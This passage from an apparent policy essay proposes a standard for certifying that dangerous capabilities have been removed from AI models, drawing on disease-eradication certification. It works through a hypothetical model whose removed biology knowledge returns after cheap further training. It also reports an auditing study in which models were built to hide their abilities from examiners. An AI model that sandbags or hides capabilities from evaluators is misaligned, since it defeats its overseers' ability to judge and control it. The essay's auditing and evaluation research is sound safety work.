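A removal passes only if

$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p, \qquad Q_h \ge \eta, \qquad D_h \le \kappa \qquad \text{for every } p,\ a \text{ and } h$$

V is again the influence that remains on path p, under attack a, at time h, and ε is its limit. Q measures how useful the model still is, and η is the minimum. D measures how far everything else has changed, and κ is the maximum. V must stay within its limit on every path, under every attack and at every time, however good the average is. At each of those times, the model must also still be useful and otherwise nearly the same.

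Evaluators have to set these limits, and decide how to allow for measurement error, before they judge the results. A claim that a capability has been removed fails if any required test fails, and is unsupported if a required test is missing. A developer cannot make a failed claim pass by leaving out the component that failed.

Two experiments in the survey show why each path needs its own test. In one, researchers removed medical questions and answers from both a model's weights and its searchable memory. The memory then returned none of the removed entries, but the model still answered 73% of the removed questions correctly. In the other, researchers planted test phrases in the memories of AI assistants and then deleted the original entries. They could still extract about a fifth of the phrases in the worst case, because the assistants had already written summaries of the entries. Deleting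 the summaries too reduced this to zero.

Xu and colleagues rated nine studies, and none had full evidence of all six kinds. They reserve the word "certificate" for a mathematical proof whose assumptions cover the model in question. WHO's certification of smallpox eradication would not have qualified, because a disease certificate records that the evidence met stated criteria. At present, a standard for AI models can offer no more than this kind of record.

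The scheme does not settle four questions that disease certifiers had to answer: who should run the tests, how to establish that the testers are competent, how strict the limits should be, and what to do if the capability comes back.

### Nine requirements and where they come from

Two other proposals help fill the gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside auditors could check AI companies' safety claims, and *Safety Cases* (2024) gives a standard form for inability arguments. Neither deals with removal specifically, and the rest of the standard below is inferred from disease practice.

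| Requirement | Published AI proposal | Disease practice |
|---|---|---|
| Graded claim | Xu and colleagues | Elimination kept separate from eradication |
| Capability defined beforehand | *Safety Cases*; Brundage and colleagues | Smallpox defined as visible illness |
| Evaluators who pass a positive control | *Safety Cases*, in part | Older children in the scar surveys |
| Confidence set by the harm | Kaur's decision rule | Cautious design prevalence for polio |
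| Reservoir inventory | Xu and colleagues | Register of variola stocks |
| Independent assessors, some of them sceptics | Brundage and colleagues, on independence only | Indonesia's commission |
| Expiry rule | Brundage and colleagues | Repeated verification of measles elimination |
| Triggers for withdrawal | Brundage and colleagues; the European code | Twelve-month limit for measles |
| Response plan | Casper and colleagues, in part | Vaccine reserve and rumour register |

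### What the claim covers

A standard should require the developer to make one of three claims. "Suppressed" means the model may still have the capability but does not show it under stated conditions. "Removed from this model" means the capability cannot be recovered from the weights within a stated budget. "Absent from this system" means the model cannot provide the dangerous help even with its search tools, memory and documents. The third claim suits a service that the developer runs, but it means little for an open-weight model because each user builds a different system around the model.

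*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Xu et al., 2026) draws a similar line between claims about a model and claims about a whole system. It separates systems that are dangerous but restricted from systems that are incapable however anyone modifies or uses them. But it lists refusal training as support for arguments that a system is incapable, which would let a developer describe a suppressed capability as a missing one. The grades are useful only if refusals never count as evidence of removal.

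The standard should next define the capability. It can do this as inability arguments already do, with a set of tasks that a model would have to manage before it could help cause a disaster. *Safety Cases* calls these proxy tasks, and requires the model to fail them even after evaluators have tried to train it to succeed. Brundage and colleagues also propose that evaluators register their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results.

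The registered plan for a removal claim should specify the kinds of further training that the evaluators will use, because a developer who was free to choose the test could pick one that suited its method. Fan and colleagues found that methods that push a model's answers away from its original ones generally held up better against training on the removed subject, while methods that scramble activations held up better against training on unrelated subjects.

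Ordinary development can also change how removal methods rank. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tests a method that gathers hazardous knowledge into separate parts of a model, which the developer then removes. On one model, Gemma 4, RMU and another method at first left the model with less knowledge of hazardous biology than this method did. They lost that advantage after the models went through the same standard post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw model into a product. Evaluators should therefore test the finished product, once it has been through every stage that could bring the knowledge back.

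The plan must also state how much effort the removal has to withstand. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the absence of information at release cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They also question how much of the durability in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments came from filtering.

### Who tests it, and how well

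The standard should require evaluators to pass a positive control first. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind trial of this kind, in which a small team examined five models and tried to identify which were hiding abilities. In the first round, the team judged one model correctly, missing one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagging all three that were not. With more methods and another 80 hours, it judged two correctly.

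The trial involved only one team and a handful of models, too few for a reliable error rate, and the models' builders were trying to fool the examiners. But a clean report from a team with that record would still be weak evidence that a capability was gone. The trial also supports including harmless decoys among the controls, because without them a team could pass by flagging every model.

The required confidence should depend on the harm a false certificate would do. Where Kaur's rule requires 99%, tests that start from even odds that the capability is gone can reach it only if the chance that they share a blind spot is at most 1%. Nobody could defend a figure that low for a frontier model today. The certificate should therefore state a confidence only for the attacks the evaluators listed, and note that it does not cover others.

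The standard must include a right to inspect the reservoirs listed in the inventory. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, rather than just calling the claim unsupported. That is the better rule for reservoirs on the developer's own premises, but auditors may be unable to inspect a public website or a foreign supplier through no fault of the developer.

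Brundage and colleagues borrow heavily from financial auditing in their rules on independence. Payment must not depend on the result, the lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company, and people who move between the auditor and the company should observe a waiting period. Other industries treat an auditor as compromised once a single client supplies 10 or 15% of its fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that this limit would be hard to keep with so few frontier developers. They also want research into ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

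Their safeguards keep out people who want the claim confirmed. WHO's commission for Indonesia also included people who expected the claim to be wrong, and an AI standard should do the same. A public health agency could nominate one assessor, and a research group that has broken earlier removals could nominate another. Each should be able to add tests and publish a dissent. A rival developer would also have the skill, but it might gain from delaying a competitor, so it should advise but not vote.

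### When the claim stops being true

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or be downgraded when one of them changes materially. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. The standard could avoid some disputes by naming events that always count, such as new weights or a published recovery method. It could also include an end date and a stated level of effort.

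A credible report that someone has recovered the capability should suspend the certificate immediately, to avoid a delay like the one over American measles. The assessors can then decide whether to restore it. A false report would restrict the developer's service for some weeks, so to discourage frivolous reports, the assessors could require a demonstration on the registered tasks in a secure setting.

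The response plan should be in place before the capability is certified as removed, just as the Global Commission's vaccine reserve was in place before smallpox was certified as eradicated. For a private model, the plan would name a person with the authority to restrict access, and it would keep the old filters ready to switch on. It could also offer a standing reward, like WHO's for smallpox, to the first person who recovers the capability and reports it privately.

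The developer of an open-weight model needs most of its response plan in place before release, because afterward it can only warn the sites that host the model and the authorities who would deal with an attack. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access in stages, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and strengthen its safeguards while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

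### An invented model goes before the assessors

Heron is a hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters. Its developer filtered weapons-related biology out of the training text and kept a twin trained on the unfiltered text in secure storage. The developer wants to publish Heron's weights and claims that the capability is "removed from this model".

Before testing, the assessors register 400 written tasks on finding faults in laboratory plans for harmless organisms. A panel of biologists has judged that a model scoring below 20% could not give an inexperienced person useful help, so the upper end of the 95% margin of error for the model's score must be under 20%. An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data scores 38%. The capability must also stay removed after further training on 10 billion tokens of text about the subject.

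Such training sounds expensive but is not. Training takes roughly six arithmetical operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{10} = 1.8 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 1,250 hours for the attack, which would cost $3,750 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Training Heron on the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used on their smaller model would cost about $110. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps of further training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether collecting the training text would be much of an obstacle.

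The evaluators first face 20 copies of the twin that another team has trained to hide the capability, mixed with 10 harmless decoys. They uncover the capability in 18 of the copies and wrongly accuse one decoy, which is within the registered limits. They then test Heron:

| Test | Score | Upper end of margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and expert sessions | 9% | 12% | Pass |
| Same test after compression to 4 bits | 10% | 13% | Pass |
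| After further training on unrelated text | 12% | 16% | Pass |
| With a search tool and scientific papers | 15% | 19% | Pass |
| After further training on the subject | 31% | 36% | Fail |

Heron scored three points below the twin on ordinary college biology, within the registered limit of five. The deciding result is in the last row of the table, where Heron passed 20% after 1.5 billion tokens, or about $560 of computing.

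The inventory has five entries: the weights, connected documents, the twin and earlier checkpoints, the text the filter removed, and a version of Heron trained before the filter was complete, which the developer lent to a contractor. The contractor refuses an inspection, so tests are complete for only four of the five entries, and three of those passed. Xu and colleagues suggest publishing the shares tested and passed, here 80% and 60%, but neither is a grade. If the developer listed ten secure checkpoints separately instead of as one entry, the shares would rise to 93% and 86% although nothing else had changed.

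The assessors do not certify Heron. As the smallpox commissions did, they state what would satisfy them. The developer has to find a removal method that withstands the full 10 billion tokens, and it has to recover or inspect the contractor's copy. It may not narrow the claim now to exclude further training, but it could submit a new claim that the capability is absent from a private service built on Heron, where users cannot retrain the model. The assessors would then have to test that service's tools and memory.

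Heron may have known nothing about the subject until the further training taught it. For an open-weight model this makes no difference, since the attacker gets the help either way, but it means a developer can do everything right and still fail. Any capable model can learn a subject from enough good text, so an open-weight model can pass or fail only relative to a given budget for further training.

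The 20% threshold is the weakest part of the procedure because it depends on the biologists' judgement. Heron would have passed every test at a threshold of 40%, and at 45% the unfiltered twin would have passed too, so a certificate would not have shown that the capability had been removed. Testing the twin is an easy way to find out whether a threshold is too loose.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

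The formulas for polio treat detection as a matter of chance. Unlike a virus, a person who wants a weapon can deliberately look for an attack that the evaluators missed. Xu and colleagues' condition partly accounts for this because it depends on the worst result rather than the average.

Disease certifiers also faced deception, as when Indian officials hid smallpox outbreaks, but those officials weren't trying to bring the disease back. Arms control is a closer model. Brundage and colleagues based the highest of their four levels of assurance partly on arms-treaty verification, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections. They think that level is infeasible today. It is also aimed at companies that cheat, so it would do little against a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. For open-weight models the objection largely holds, and certifiers can promise only that recovering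 the capability will cost more than a stated amount.

A model may also rediscover a capability after it has been removed. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that has forgotten one way to make a harmful chemical might derive another from the chemistry it still knows. They offer this as a possibility, not an experimental finding. Vaccine-derived polio is a partial parallel, and the polio certification commission (GCC) wants separate proof that this form of the disease is gone.

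Defining the capability by its result answers much of this objection. In Heron's tasks, a correct answer would count whether the model remembered it or reasoned its way there. But the experts who design such tasks work from the routes to harm they can think of, and a more capable model may find another. Removing more of the surrounding science might remedy this, but Barez and colleagues point out that a model with no detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in its own work.

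Speed is a practical difficulty because developers replace their leading models within months. Polio certifiers watch for at least two years, but evaluators do not need to watch for long because they can test many copies of a model at once. Finding the money and the people is harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that their most basic level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes weeks or a few months. The next level costs $1 million or more and takes several months, so the developer might retire the model just as the certificate arrived.

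Assessors can reuse some of their work from one model to the next, such as the tasks, the trained evaluators and the inventory, but they have to test each model again because unlearning can affect two similar models differently. An open-weight model still needs a certificate after it is replaced, because people go on using the old weights. Assessors therefore have to keep monitoring it, even if its developer no longer does.

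Testing for a dangerous capability can spread the hazard it is meant to contain. Janet Parker died of smallpox that came from a research laboratory. A removal test carries a similar risk because it needs hazardous questions and answers, and often a model that still has the capability. *RepSelect* (2026), a study of a new unlearning method, used only existing public tests because collecting and releasing harmful text creates a risk of misuse. Brundage and colleagues add that in biology even an answer key may be too dangerous to publish. Xu and colleagues warn that someone who can compare a model before and after removal may learn what its developer took out.

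Proxy tasks with harmless organisms avoid some of this, and evaluators can run the remaining tests in a secure environment that the developer cannot observe. But secrecy makes the finding harder to check. Smallpox commissions could publish almost all their evidence, because a list of villages without smallpox helped nobody spread it. An AI certificate could state the type of attack, the effort and the result, with the exact prompts and training text shared only with a small oversight body. Outsiders would have to trust that body, which is a good reason to include sceptics on it.

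The last danger is that people will trust a certificate too readily. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests for retrained models, developers will have a reason to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could become "a checkbox exercise".

Careful wording of a certificate helps. At the lowest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors report only that after three weeks of testing "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". But that would soon become "certified safe" in a press release. Limiting what a certificate allows a developer to do is a stronger protection. It could let the developer relax one named safeguard on one named model while monitoring stays in place. In the 2016 polio vaccine switch, by contrast, countries gave up their main protection against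 type 2 virus.

### Assessing the total risk instead

Some researchers would not certify removal at all, because the chance of a disaster is what matters to the public, and removing a capability is only one way to lower it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments only at first. As models improve, it expects them to cross the capability thresholds, and developers will then have to argue that capable models will not cause unacceptable harm. This has already happened for some private models, such as Claude Opus 5.

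Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges one part of a company's work as if it were the whole. For example, a developer might publish a model with the capability removed while its staff use a more dangerous model internally with weak security. A certificate for the published model would be accurate, but it would draw attention away from the internal one.

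The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose an already released open-weight model scores 24% on Heron's tasks without further training. Heron failed certification, but an assessor of total risk could reasonably approve its release, because an attacker would have little reason to spend $560 retraining Heron to reach 20%, and biologists would get a useful new tool.

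That reasoning is sound for one release but dangerous as a general rule. If every developer may publish a model that scores three points above the best one available, five releases raise the level from 24% to 39%, slightly above Heron's unfiltered twin. Each developer could correctly argue that it had added little. A fixed threshold prevents this gradual increase, but only if it applies to every developer.

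Total risk is also much harder to estimate than a test score. An assessor would need to know how many people might attempt an attack, how skilled they are, how much the model helps them and how often each safeguard fails. Nobody has good figures for most of these, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions of whoever does the calculation, usually the developer. If the model's weights are open, users can switch off the filters and nobody can monitor them, so any argument that the risk is low depends mostly on what the model can do.

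Governments certified smallpox as eradicated because they wanted to stop vaccinating. They manage the many infections at Dowdle's level of "control" without declaring them gone. The same division would suit AI. The removal standard should apply when a developer wants to drop a safeguard or publish the weights on the grounds that the capability is gone. A developer that keeps its safeguards can treat the capability as present and have its total risk assessed.

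Even then, the assessors' measurements will often be more useful than their verdict. A health agency deciding how to prepare for Heron's release would learn more from the figures of 1.5 billion tokens and $560 than from a verdict of "removed".
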